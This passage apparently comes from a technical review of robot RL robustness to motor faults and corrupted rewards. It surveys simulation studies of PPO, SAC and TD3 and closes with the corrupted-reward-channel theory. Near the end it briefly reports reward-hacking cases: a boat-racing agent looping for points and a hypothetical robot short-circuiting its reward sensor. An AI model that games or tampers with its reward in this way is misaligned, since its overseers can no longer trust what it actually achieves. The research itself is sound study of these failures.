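Halving the motor's strength (k = 0.5) lowers the return by about 2 points. Weakening it further to k = 0.3 lowers the return by another 47, and slightly below that the system becomes unstable. Testing only at k = 0.5 would make this policy look very tolerant of a weakened motor. The gentle policy, u = −0.3x, already becomes unstable when k falls below 0.667, although the two policies' returns are hard to tell apart at full motor strength.

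Noise also does more harm when the actuator is weak. Random noise of variance σ² gives x a variance of σ² times the figure in the last column, so the same noise produces 2.7 times as much variance in x at half strength as at full strength.

A policy that receives the value of k can command u = −0.7x/k instead. The motor then delivers −0.7x, and c returns to 0.5. If the policy divides by an estimate k̂, c becomes 1.2 − 0.7k/k̂, and the system is stable as long as k̂ is between about a third of k and 3.5 times k. Within that range, a poor estimate makes the correction slow or jerky, but feedback still brings x back to zero.

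### Saturation and the point of no return

Real motors have a maximum force. Suppose commands must lie between −1 and 1, like the walker's torques, so the motor can change x by at most k per step. The strongest correction takes a positive x to 1.2x − k, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5k. Above 5k, the error grows whatever the policy commands. A healthy motor (k = 1) can bring the system back from anywhere below 5, but a motor at k = 0.2 can do so only from below 1.

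The compensating command −0.7x/k restores the old behaviour exactly until it reaches its limit at x = 1.43k. Between 1.43k and 5k, the system still recovers, but more slowly than a healthy system.

Compensation also has to begin in time. At k = 0.2, x grows by 6% per step under the firm policy without compensation, so an error of 0.5 passes 1 after twelve steps. Compensation saves the system if it begins at the tenth step, but not if it begins at the fifteenth.

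A second motor would help. If two motors each command −0.35x and one fails, c rises only to 0.85. The surviving motor can then double its command to bring c back to 0.5, but it can recover only from errors up to 5, compared with 10 for both motors together. Legged robots have only some of this redundancy, because a hip can do some but not all of a knee's work.

### How much of the loss can adaptation recover?

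Suppose a walker has a clean return of 4,000, a weak knee cuts it to 1,000, and the best possible policy for the weakened body would score 3,000. Adaptation can then recover at most 2,000 of the 3,000 lost points. Retention compares only 1,000 with 4,000, so a low value could mean either that the policy adapts badly or that the fault prevents any policy from scoring well.

Nobody knows the best possible score for a complex damaged robot, but retraining gives a lower bound. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues, 2024) continued training PPO and SAC after hardware faults in two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and an arm that reaches for a target. Both algorithms returned to near-normal performance, within minutes on the low-dimensional arm task and within days on the high-dimensional Ant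 task. Most of the performance lost to those faults was therefore recoverable, but retraining takes too long to help a robot that is about to fall.

Schoepp and colleagues also compared keeping and discarding what the learner had acquired before the fault. On Ant, keeping PPO's trained network was the safest choice for every fault, while keeping SAC's gave mixed results. SAC also has a replay buffer, and keeping it helped when the old experience matched the damaged robot's behaviour but hurt otherwise. The stored steps record how the healthy robot responded to commands, so the critic may keep learning from dynamics that no longer apply. PPO avoids this problem because it discards its data after each update.

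Some faults make a task impossible for any policy. In *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve by 180 degrees with some of its joints stuck at random angles. Certain combinations of three stuck joints make this impossible, so they tested only one or two stuck joints at a time and excluded angles that would jam the valve. Their success rates therefore cover only faults that some policy could in principle handle. A test that included impossible faults would give an equally good policy a lower score.

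### Fixed torque errors on simulated robots

Motors can also deliver more torque than the policy commands. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) multiplied the torque at each joint by a separate factor, 1 + δ, that stayed constant over time, as it would for a damaged or wrongly modelled motor. They limited δ to between −0.5 and 0.5, so each joint received 0.5 to 1.5 times the commanded torque.

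They searched for the most harmful factors using differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate combinations, mixes them to make new ones, and replaces a candidate when the new one gives a lower return. They averaged each return over 100 simulated walks. They targeted two PPO policies, one for Ant, which has eight joints, and one for Humanoid, a two-legged robot with seventeen.

Ant's return dropped markedly at limits of 0.3 and above. The worst combination at 0.5 raised the hip and ankle torques of three legs by 33% to 49% and left the fourth leg almost unchanged (−1% at the hip and +9% at the ankle). The late candidates concentrated on the hip and ankle of the leg that contributed most to walking, where the extra torque pushed the body upwards and tended to tip it over. The search could have halved any of the torques instead, so uneven extra torque seems to harm this policy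 more than an equally large reduction.

Humanoid's return did not change at any limit up to 0.5. Otomo and colleagues suggest that the robot fell often in training and its policy learned to avoid falling, or that joint torques affect its walk less because fewer feet touch the ground. They tested neither explanation. Differential evolution did no better than random search on this robot, which could mean that the policy is robust or that the search failed among seventeen factors.

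Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, applied the same kind of error to policies from several algorithms. The factors stayed fixed within each episode and changed between episodes, with a limit of 0.3 on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Ant. The table gives mean returns over 1,000 episodes for the policies trained by interacting with the environment, with retention in brackets.

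| Policy | Clean | Random factors | Worst factors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2529 | 1456 (58%) | 346 (14%) |
| SAC, Hopper | 3148 | 1945 (62%) | 445 (14%) |
| TD3, Hopper | 3439 | 2706 (79%) | 487 (14%) |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 6822 | 6579 (96%) | 5985 (88%) |
| SAC, HalfCheetah | 7664 | 5610 (73%) | 2841 (37%) |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 7076 | 5801 (82%) | 3713 (52%) |
| PPO, Ant | 5698 | 4975 (87%) | 2654 (47%) |
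| SAC, Ant | 6070 | 4226 (70%) | 942 (16%) |
| TD3, Ant | 5154 | 3349 (65%) | 685 (13%) |

The averages don't show how much the results differed between faults. TD3's return on Hopper had a standard deviation of 2 without errors and 1,130 with random factors. The factors stayed the same throughout each episode, so the wider spread suggests that some combinations barely affected the robot while others made it fall early.

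Under random factors, PPO kept the largest share on HalfCheetah and Ant, and TD3 did on Hopper. The Ant result reverses the one for random noise, where Nie and colleagues found that PPO kept 82% and TD3 98%. The two studies differ in both the kind of error and the implementations. Ayabe and colleagues took SAC and TD3 from one software library and trained PPO separately, so PPO's lead may be partly due to the code. Their standard deviations cover only variation across test episodes, not across separate training runs.

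Their main comparison concerned *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without letting it act. They tested three offline methods (BCQ, IQL and TD3+BC, an offline version of TD3) on recordings from well-trained "expert" policies, less-trained "medium" ones, or both. The top row of the table averages PPO, SAC and TD3, and the other rows average the three offline methods. Each cell gives the clean return, the return under random factors and the return under the worst factors found.

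| Training data | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own experience | 7187 / 5997 / 4180 | 5641 / 4183 / 1427 |
| Expert recordings | 10814 / 7756 / 595 | 4467 / 3090 / −1280 |
| Expert and medium recordings | 9756 / 7439 / 1817 | 4323 / 3483 / 1459 |
| Medium recordings | 5536 / 5103 / 3281 | 3980 / 3247 / 1711 |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are more vulnerable, and the worst-case figures on these two robots support this for expert recordings. The other rows suggest that the training data is the main cause. On Ant, adding medium recordings hardly changed the clean return but raised the worst-case return from −1,280 to 1,459, about the same as for policies that had learned by acting. Less skilled policies get into more situations, so their recordings give the learner more varied examples. On HalfCheetah this explanation is less certain, because the medium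 policies also earned only about half the expert return and may have had more unused capacity.

Altering the recordings did not produce robust policies. Ayabe and colleagues multiplied the recorded commands by random or worst-case factors but kept the recorded outcomes. Random factors changed the worst-case returns only modestly, while worst-case factors cut the average clean return on HalfCheetah from 10,814 to 857. Each altered step pairs a command with the result of a different command, so the data misrepresent the physics instead of showing the effects of a weak motor. The result is therefore little evidence about training on faults that actually happen to the robot.

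### Five ways to prepare a legged robot

Several groups published controllers in 2026 that prepare for faults in advance, so that the robot need not retrain after one.

Zhang and colleagues use a small network, HealthNet, to estimate the remaining strength k of every joint from the last ten steps of observations and commands. The policy receives these estimates as extra inputs. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a detector to choose between specialist policies that share their first layers. It considers four conditions for the Go2: no fault, a failed front-left leg, a failed hind-left leg, and two failed hind legs.

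The policy in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* controls Kyon, a four-legged robot weighing 68 kg, and sets the stepping frequency as well as the joint targets. A heavy robot has less spare torque than a small one and cannot recover as easily by taking quick steps. During training, the critic receives a list of failed joints, and the policy network learns to reproduce the critic's internal summary from three time steps of ordinary observations.

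*Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that receive no information about faults. The policy network is built around the structure of the Go1, another small four-legged robot. Information passes between connected joints and through extra units that each represent a whole leg or the whole ring of hips. The fault is a lower maximum torque at two joints, so it is a case of saturation.

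Zhong and colleagues put an arm on a Go2, which makes balance harder because the robot tilts its body to extend the arm's reach. A fault estimator gives the probability that each leg joint has failed. A posture module uses these probabilities to change tilts that would put weight on a faulty leg.

| Design | Fault information for the policy | Untreated baseline under faults | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
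| Joint-health estimate | Estimated strength of each joint | Return of 12.4 on Go2 on flat ground, against 36.1 with the method | None |
| Specialist policies | Detected fault selects the specialist | None; the baseline also trained on faults | Go2 demonstration |
| Learned gait timing | None explicit; inferred from recent observations | None; every variant trained on faults | Kyon on flat ground |
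| Body-structure prior | None | Return of 16.9, against 33.9 without a fault | None |
| Arm on a Go2 | Estimated fault probability of each joint | 29% survival with one limp joint, against 81% with the method | 180 trials, without a baseline |

All the locomotion experiments train with PPO, except the Walker tests by Zhang and colleagues, which use an algorithm that plans with a learned model. The PPO experiments show what can be added to PPO, but not whether SAC or TD3 would have coped better with the same faults.

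Knee faults were the hardest to handle in both studies that compared joints on four-legged robots. With a limp knee, Kyon often switched to walking on three legs, whereas after a hip fault it could still use the damaged leg. On the Go2 with an arm, the untreated controller, Robo-Duet, failed immediately when a knee had a tenth of its normal torque or none. It survived 39% to 50% of trials with a failed hip or thigh joint, even when the joint produced no torque.

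Robo-Duet survived 56% of trials on average with one joint locked and 29% with one joint limp, which fits the earlier point that a stiff knee can still carry weight.

### What training on faults buys, and what it costs

You, Shamsi and colleagues separate the causes most clearly, because they trained each network both with and without faults and tested every version on healthy and damaged robots. The test faults limited pairs of joints to between zero and half of their normal maximum torque, and the policies had not seen these pairs fail together in training. The table shows the mean return over three seeds.

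| Network | Training | Healthy robot | Two weak joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Healthy only | 33.9 | 16.9 |
| Plain | With faults | 24.9 | 20.0 |
| Body-structured | Healthy only | 32.6 | 15.6 |
| Body-structured | With faults | 27.2 | 22.4 |

Training on faults raised the plain network's return by about 3 points on damaged robots but lowered it by 9 on healthy ones. Its retention, the share of its healthy-robot return that it keeps on damaged robots, rose from 50% to 80%, mostly because its return on healthy robots fell. A user whose robot is healthy most of the time would get a lower average return after this training.

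The policy also became more cautious. On damaged robots, the share of episodes without a fall rose from 69% to 88%, but the error in following the commanded speed grew from 0.21 to 0.32, and on healthy robots it grew about sixfold. The plain network seems to have learned mainly to stay upright.

Zhang and colleagues also report results for a policy trained on faults but without health estimates. On flat ground with the Go2, it scored 18.2, compared with 12.4 for the untreated policy and 36.1 for the full method, so training on faults alone gave about a quarter of the full method's gain. That share was about 5% for Cassie, a two-legged robot, on flat ground and about 40% for Walker going backwards. In a task where an arm stacks cubes, training on faults alone lowered the success rate from 12.2% to 11.1%, while the full method raised it to 27.4%.

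Some of the larger percentages in this work are hard to interpret without absolute values. The 928% improvement on Cassie with six to eight weak joints is a rise from 3.9 to 40.5, so it mostly reflects how completely the untreated policy had failed. The health-aware policy also did worse than the untreated one in some conditions, ranging from 6% of them on the Go2 to 18% on the arm. Zhang and colleagues do not report clean returns beside these scores, so it is unknown how much of the total loss the method recovers.

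### What fault information adds

The rest of the gain in these experiments came with the health estimates. But HealthNet reads ten past steps, while the comparison policy receives only the current observation. A policy can detect a weak motor by comparing a command with its result, so part of the gain could come from access to past steps rather than from the health estimates themselves. In *Adaptive Gait Timing*, adding one past step to the current observation gave the largest improvement, and memories of up to seven steps added little more. A policy that received the true fault and noise-free readings still did best.

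Zhong and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of explicit fault information, because their leg policy receives 30 steps of history with or without the fault estimator. When one joint kept a tenth of its torque, the robot survived 92% of trials with the estimator and 68% without it. When the joint was limp, the figures were 81% and 53%. In the trials without the estimator, the posture module was still given the true fault. A network can in principle infer the fault from the history, but learning to do so from reward alone appears to be difficult. Training a separate estimator on known fault labels makes it easier.

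In the same ablation, Robo-Duet, which has no fault-tolerance mechanism, survived about 38% of trials at a tenth of the torque and 29% with a limp joint. The version without the estimator raised these figures by 30 and 23 percentage points, which suggests how much training on faults and adapting posture help together. Adding the estimator raised them by another 24 and 28 points, so on this robot fault information improved survival about as much as all the other changes combined.

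The estimator must also identify a fault in time for the controller to compensate. In a simulated test, it identified the faulty joint about 0.05 seconds (two to three controller steps) after the fault began.

It is less clear how precise the information must be. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the separate estimates for each joint with a single number for the robot's overall condition, performance fell to 82% of the full method's, and with no health input it fell to 75%. Knowing which joint is weak therefore matters more than knowing that something is weak. However, Zhong and colleagues' estimator worked well even though its training labels marked each joint only as healthy or faulty, and a rough value of k is enough in the one-number system.

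Yang and colleagues found that SAC did not learn a successful policy without information on the state of the joints. PPO policies without such information still improved in the body-structure experiments, but the faults there were different. In the hand, a damaged joint was stuck at an unknown angle and its sensor always read zero, so the policy could not tell where the finger was. The Go1's sensors kept working, so they showed when a weak joint moved too little.

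### When the architecture helps

The body-structured network outperformed the plain network on damaged robots only after training with faults. When trained only on healthy robots, it scored 15.6 on damaged ones, slightly below the plain network's 16.9. After training with faults, it scored 22.4 to the plain network's 20.0 and lost less performance on healthy robots. This advantage seems to come from the extra units for whole legs and hips, because a version without them scored only 18.6. The structure apparently makes it easier to learn to compensate for faults, but the network still has to be trained with them. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the results cover only three seeds and one robot.

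Specialist policies matched a single PPO network on healthy robots and outperformed it under every fault, with the largest margin when both hind legs had failed. Specialists with 32 units per layer performed about as well as a single network with 128. Turrisi and colleagues attribute this to the very different movements required, since a Go2 whose hind legs have failed has to drag its body. However, the detected fault is used to select the specialist and is not among the policy's listed observations. A single network with the same observations would have to infer the fault, so the specialists' advantage may come partly from this extra information. Testing a single network that receives the detected fault as an input would show how much of the advantage comes from specialization.

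Specialisation also requires more data, because each specialist learns only from the robots that have its fault. Turrisi and colleagues used more than 16,000 simulated robots to give each of the four specialists about 4,000. Covering every combination of weak joints in this way would be impractical. They also change the reward with the fault, and no longer reward a normal body height when two legs fail. This is sensible when the loss is unrecoverable, but it means that returns under different faults are not on the same scale.

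The posture module on the Go2 with an arm helped mainly with severe faults. It raised survival from 90% to 92% when a joint kept a tenth of its torque and from 70% to 81% when the joint was limp. When the rear-right hip kept a tenth of its torque, the module reduced the volume the arm could reach from 0.84 to 0.82 cubic metres, probably because it avoided tilts that the robot could have managed.

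After a knee fault, the policy with learned gait timing stepped more regularly and moved more smoothly than a comparison policy without it, though both switched to three legs. The two policies also had different reward terms for stepping, so the gait timing may not be the only cause of these differences.

### Results on real robots

Zhong and colleagues ran the largest hardware test. Their robot picked an object off the ground and placed it on a table, with 20 trials for each combination of three table heights and three kinds of fault. It stayed upright in 164 of 180 trials and completed the task in 139. At the lowest table, with one joint at partial strength, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. At the highest, which requires a steep upward tilt, it succeeded in 13 of 20 with a limp joint and 9 of 20 with a locked joint, a fault it had not been trained on. The posture module restricted the tilt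 in these trials to keep the robot upright, which caused some of the failures.

The other legged-robot results are demonstrations in which Kyon kept walking on flat ground after its rear-left knee lost power, and the Go2 with specialist policies crossed rocks on three legs and moved over flat ground with both hind legs switched off. None of these hardware tests, including the 180 trials, compared the method with a policy trained without it, so the improvement has been measured only in simulation.

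Yang and colleagues did run such a comparison on their real hand. Their method, which gives SAC the true state of each joint and trains it on the faults it handles worst, turned the valve with any single joint damaged. Ordinary SAC failed even with every joint intact, so much of the difference on the real hand comes from transferring the policies from simulation to hardware. In simulation, ordinary SAC didn't face that problem but still failed with many pairs of damaged joints. It relied heavily on six of the hand's nine joints, while the fault-trained policy showed no such dependence.

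## What does a corrupted reward do to training?

A corrupted reward changes what a robot learns to do, rather than limiting what it can do as a weak motor does. All of the harm happens during training, because a frozen policy doesn't use reward. The informative experiment is therefore to train a policy on the corrupted reward r̃ and then score it on the intended reward r. The drop in score depends more on the pattern of the errors than on their size. A policy can learn almost as well with large random errors in every reward, yet fail because of an error confined to a few states.

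### Noise that averages zero

Suppose every reward arrives with an independent random error of mean zero and standard deviation s. The discounted return then contains the extra terms ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …, where ε is the error at each step. These average zero, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policy is still the best. Their variances add up to

s² (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = s² / (1 − γ²)

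At γ = 0.99 this variance is about 50s², which gives a standard deviation of 7.1s. In the earlier walker example, swinging the left thigh forward was worth 10 points more than the policy's average action. With s = 1, the noise in one return is about 7 points, which is smaller than that advantage. With s = 4 it is about 28 points, and the learner has to average about eight returns to bring it down to 10.

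The algorithms don't all use full returns, so they are exposed to different amounts of this noise. TD3 and SAC train their critics on targets that each contain one received reward, so the fresh noise in each target is only s. Later rewards enter through the critic's own estimate, which already averages over many steps. PPO's advantage estimates sum prediction errors with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. With γ = 0.99 and a typical λ of 0.95, the noise in these estimates is s/√(1 − 0.9405²), or about 2.9s, if the critic is held fixed.

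PPO then divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which includes the noise. If the true advantages have a standard deviation of 3, noise with s = 1 raises the total to 4.2, so the true differences shrink to about 71% of their normal size in the update. With s = 4, they shrink to about a quarter. Normalisation keeps the update as large as before, but more of it is random.

In TD3 and SAC, a reward's error is drawn once and stored in the replay buffer, so training on the same step again repeats the error instead of averaging it out. Only other steps with similar states and actions can average it out. With common settings, SAC draws 256 stored steps for each new one, so a step recorded at time t is used about 256 × ln(N/t) times by time N. A step recorded at time 100,000 in a run of a million steps is used about 590 times by the end. PPO typically uses each step only ten times.

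Zero-mean noise can also produce a bias when the learner chooses between actions. If ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 too high on average. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates reduces this bias, but both critics train on the same stored rewards, so they can share errors.

### How much noise do the algorithms tolerate?

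Khraishi and Okhrati (2023) ran the broadest test, in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO, SAC and TD3 for a million steps on five simulated robots, with several kinds of noise, and tested the policies without noise. They used ten seeds per setting for PPO and five for SAC and TD3. The table shows mean test returns after training on clean rewards and on rewards that all had Gaussian noise of s = 1 added. In Pusher, a robot arm pushes an object to a target, and all returns are negative.

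| Task | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1686 → 1810 | 9515 → 10623 | 10124 → 9203 |
| Hopper | 1470 → 1878 | 2928 → 2484 | 2935 → 3387 |
| Humanoid | 754 → 683 | 4072 → 4722 | 4801 → 5159 |
| Pusher | −58 → −64 | −23 → −24 | −30 → −39 |
| Walker2D | 1806 → 2405 | 4767 → 4599 | 4016 → 3914 |

Seven returns rose and eight fell. The largest difference relative to the variation between seeds, TD3's on Pusher, is about two standard errors, which is unremarkable among fifteen comparisons. The noise was modest compared with the rewards. SAC's walker receives nearly 5 points per step, or close to 500 in discounted return, and the noise in that return is about 7. The results give no reason to rank the three algorithms by their tolerance of such noise, but the experiment could not have detected moderate differences between them.

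Much stronger noise may stop PPO from learning. In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a random number between −10 and 10 to half of the rewards on HalfCheetah, equivalent to s ≈ 4.1. After 120,000 steps, PPO's mean return over five seeds was −6, and four of the five runs ended with a return below zero. The noise had 17 times the variance of the noise in Khraishi and Okhrati's PPO runs, and training was an eighth as long.

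It is unclear how much of this failure the noise caused. The experiment had no control runs with clean rewards, and PPO may not learn much on HalfCheetah in 120,000 steps even without noise. In another comparison in the same paper, PPO achieved a mean return of 127 under what appears to be the same noise, and one run in five failed. Differences in configuration or chance could therefore explain much of the result.

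### Can reward noise help?

Khraishi and Okhrati tested whether noise could improve training, and for each algorithm and task they highlight the best of 90 combinations of noise type and frequency. For example, multiplying 5% of PPO's rewards by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 raised its return on the walker from 1,806 to 3,425. That gain is about 2.7 standard errors, but the largest of 90 independent differences due to chance alone would average about 2.5. Applying the same factors to 20% of the rewards gave a return of only 1,855.

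SAC's best result on HalfCheetah is even harder to credit to the noise. Its return rose from 9,515 to 11,772 when every reward received a random error of at most 0.001. SAC earns around 10 points per step on this task, and the errors change a discounted return by about 0.004 points. SAC scored above 9,515 under nearly every kind of reward noise in the study, including errors a thousand times larger, so the five runs without noise probably scored low by chance.

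Chance can also make tiny errors look harmful. With Gaussian noise of s = 0.001 on 10% of rewards, TD3 scored an average of 34% lower across the five tasks, mostly because of a very poor average on Pusher. With s = 1 noise on every reward, it scored only about 4% lower.

Gu and colleagues also report that PPO trained with noisy rewards sometimes scored higher on HalfCheetah when tested without disturbance. This result is hard to weigh because they publish only curves and give the larger noise level as 0.5 in one place and 0.15 in another. In a version of HalfCheetah that splits the joints between two agents, reward noise lowered the performance of two multi-agent forms of PPO.

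There is more reason to expect reward noise to help when rewards are rare. If a robot receives zero reward until it reaches a distant goal, its early experience gives it no basis for favouring one action over another. Random rewards push the policy in arbitrary directions, some of which may lead it to the goal. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) applies this idea to SAC and PPO, reducing the noise as training goes on. On the AntFar task, changing how long the noise lasted had little effect, with returns of 108 to 118 for SAC and 95 to 101 for PPO. These figures compare noise schedules with each other and do not measure the gain over clean rewards. Any benefit comes from exploration, so a policy that already receives frequent rewards has less to gain.

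### Random flips

Some tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If a faulty detector flips each reward with probability e, a true 1 arrives as 1 with probability 1 − e, and a true 0 arrives as 1 with probability e. The expected reward is therefore

E[r̃] = (1 − e) r + e (1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e) r

If a 0-or-1 reward is flipped with probability e = 0.2, failure earns 0.2 on average and success earns 0.8. Success earns more on average as long as e is below 0.5. At 0.5 the reward carries no information, and above 0.5 it trains the learner to fail. If the flip probability is different for failures and successes, success still earns more on average as long as the two probabilities add up to less than 1.

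Flips slow learning even when success still earns a higher average reward than failure. At e = 0.4, the gap between those averages is only 0.2, compared with 0.6 at e = 0.2, and the noise is slightly larger. Telling the two outcomes apart with the same confidence therefore takes about 13 times as much data.

The formula also adds a constant, e, which can change the best behaviour when episodes vary in length. Suppose a robot receives 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. With clean rewards, it should reach the goal as soon as possible. With flips, it receives e on average for every step it spends elsewhere. At γ = 0.99, staying away forever is worth e/(1 − γ) = 100e, and finishing now is worth 1 − e. Staying away therefore becomes the better choice once the detector's error rate, e, exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

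This reversal does not happen if every episode has the same length, or if rewards are +1 and −1. Flipping the sign of a reward r with probability e makes its expected value (1 − 2e)r, with no added constant.

### Errors of scale

The factor 1 − 2e shrinks every difference between rewards, as would a sensor that reads 40% too low. PPO's normalisation and SAC's automatic temperature adjustment both largely cancel such a change. For TD3, scaling the rewards by any positive factor does not change which action has the highest Q, although it may change the size of the training steps.

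SAC with a fixed temperature has no such protection. Flips with e = 0.2 shrink the differences between rewards to 0.6 of their size, which acts like raising the temperature by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. At a temperature of 0.2, an action worth 1 point more than another should be about 148 times as probable, but the flips reduce this to about 20 times.

The scale may also drift during training, so a replay buffer mixes rewards measured on different scales. *Reward Inflation* (2026) studies SAC with a reward scale that is deliberately and steadily increased. On four simulated robot tasks with Gaussian noise on observations, rewards and actions, SAC did as well with 2% inflation as without it, or slightly better. The noise reduced performance in both cases. A slow drift in scale therefore seems much less dangerous than the constant errors described next.

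### A constant added to every reward

If a task never ends, adding a constant b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy, so the best policy does not change. If episodes can end early, a positive b favors longer episodes and a negative b favors shorter ones.

The walker shows how this can mislead a learner even when the best policy stays the same. With b = −2, walking at 3 metres per second still earns about 2 points per step, but standing still loses 1 point per step. A policy that can't yet walk so does better by falling over at once than by standing for the whole episode, and it may never stay upright long enough to learn to walk.

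*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests SAC with an extra reward at every step, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and spread 0.2. Performance fell on HalfCheetah and Ant but rose on Hopper. The paper attributes the losses to an unstable value signal. The gain on Hopper may come from the extra reward of about 1 for every step before a fall, which helps a one-legged robot learn to stay up. A run with zero-mean noise would have separated the effect of the noise from the effect of adding a constant.

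Adding a constant to every reward can also damage training when it leaves the task unchanged. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks that continue indefinitely. Some tasks put a fallen robot back on its feet, but rewards after the reset still counted, so the learner could not gain or lose the constant by falling. The table shows five of the tasks. Each figure is the percentage change in the policy's margin over random actions, after subtracting the constant, so −100% means the policy ended no better than random.

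| Task | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −70% | −55% | −96% |
| Ant | −63% | −85% | −126% |
| Hopper | −28% | −21% | −70% |
| Humanoid | −46% | −114% | −132% |
| Walker2D | −44% | −44% | −69% |

The median change over all 15 tasks was −38% for PPO, −44% for SAC and −70% for TD3. Subtracting 100 from every reward had similar effects.

The constant hurts training through errors in the critic's estimates. At γ = 0.99, it adds 10,000 to every value, while the difference between a good and a bad action may be 10 points. An error of 0.1% in the critic's estimate is then as large as the difference the policy has to learn from. PPO's normalisation cannot remove errors that differ from state to state, because it subtracts the same mean from every advantage in a group. When Wan and colleagues subtracted a running estimate of the average reward from each reward, the constant no longer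 mattered. This confirms that the constant had made the values harder to estimate without making the tasks themselves harder.

TD3 lost the most in these experiments, but the order of the algorithms varies by task, and SAC lost more than PPO on Ant and Humanoid. The constant was also very large compared with the 4 to 13 points per step that the trained policies normally earned. A constant of 1 would add only 100 to each value and should harm training much less.

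### Errors tied to particular states or actions

The errors discussed so far have had the same average in every state. Suppose instead that the walker's speed sensor reads 5 metres per second too high whenever the torso leans forward by more than 0.8 radians. An episode ends at 1 radian, so a policy could shuffle along between those two angles. An upright walker that earns a true reward of 4 points per step has a value of about 400. A leaning walker earns a true reward of only 1.5 points per step but receives 6.5, so its value appears to be 650. Training therefore favours leaning, and the true return over 1,000 steps falls from 4,000 to 1,500.

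If 1% of steps early in training fall within the faulty range, this error averages 0.05 points per step, far less than the noise that the three algorithms tolerated on five robots. But training changes the policy to increase the received reward, so the policy visits the faulty range more and more often. Collecting more data does not help, because every visit repeats the same error and reinforces it in the critic's estimates.

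Errors in the other direction do less harm. If the sensor reads too low in some posture, the policy avoids that posture and loses at most the difference between the best behaviour and the next best. It may also stop collecting data in that posture, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

The critic spreads the error to states where the sensor works correctly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single false reward of 5 points raises the estimated value of a state 100 steps earlier by about 1.8 points, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If the policy can stay in the faulty range indefinitely, the false value there reaches 500 points.

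TD3 and SAC can keep learning from corrupted rewards after the sensor is repaired. If a fault affects the first 200,000 steps, those steps still make up half of a large replay buffer at step 400,000 and a fifth of it at step 1,000,000. PPO's next batch after the repair contains only correct rewards. Its policy may still lean, however, and PPO has to find the better, upright gait through exploration.

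*Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) defines two reward disturbances to separate random from systematic errors. The first adds fresh Gaussian noise to each reward query, so the same action gets a different score each time. The second adds a fixed bump to the reward around the zero action, with a height proportional to the highest true reward. The bump affects only actions near zero when it is narrow, but widening it also distorts the comparison between the good actions.

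TD3's target noise only partly protects against such a bump. In one dimension, it reduces the peak of a bump of width 0.05 to about a quarter of its original height, which weakens the false value that spreads to earlier states. But the reward received for the current action still contains the full bump, so the policy can still move toward its peak.

Some errors that depend on the state are harmless. Suppose the error at each step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state that is zero when an episode ends. In the discounted sum, the terms cancel from one step to the next, as they did in the performance-difference identity, and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change. A sensor produces nearly this kind of error if it reads too high as a leg swings forward and too low by almost the same amount as the leg swings back. Errors are dangerous when a policy can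 collect them repeatedly without later errors cancelling the gain.

### When the learner cannot tell which rewards are wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) whether a sufficiently intelligent learner could work out which rewards to distrust. In one of their examples, a boat-racing program circled a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for a high score, and lost every race. In another, an imagined household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

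They describe these cases with a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which a corruption function C turns into the reward the learner observes. C can act differently in each state. The shower's function turns every true reward into 1. The learner observes only the corrupted rewards, but its success depends on the true ones. Its *regret* is how much less true reward it collects than a policy that knows the whole environment, including the corruption.

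Their first result is an impossibility theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any learner is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The proof pairs each world with an opposite one, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function first reverses this change and then acts as before. The learner therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true returns in the two worlds must add up to t, so a learner that earns 900 points out of 1,000 in one world earns 100 in the other.

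The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the corruption may take any form, including a complete reversal of good and bad, and that the learner has no other evidence about the true reward. It does not apply if the designer can rule out such a reversal or verify the rewards in some states. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward.

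Their second theorem is more informative because it assumes a much easier problem. The number of corrupt states has a known upper limit, and two corrupt states are enough for the result. The learner can reach every state and stay in any of them. High rewards are common. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least one half. Even so, in some sets of environments that meet these conditions, the long-run regret per step of two idealised learners reaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, this is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

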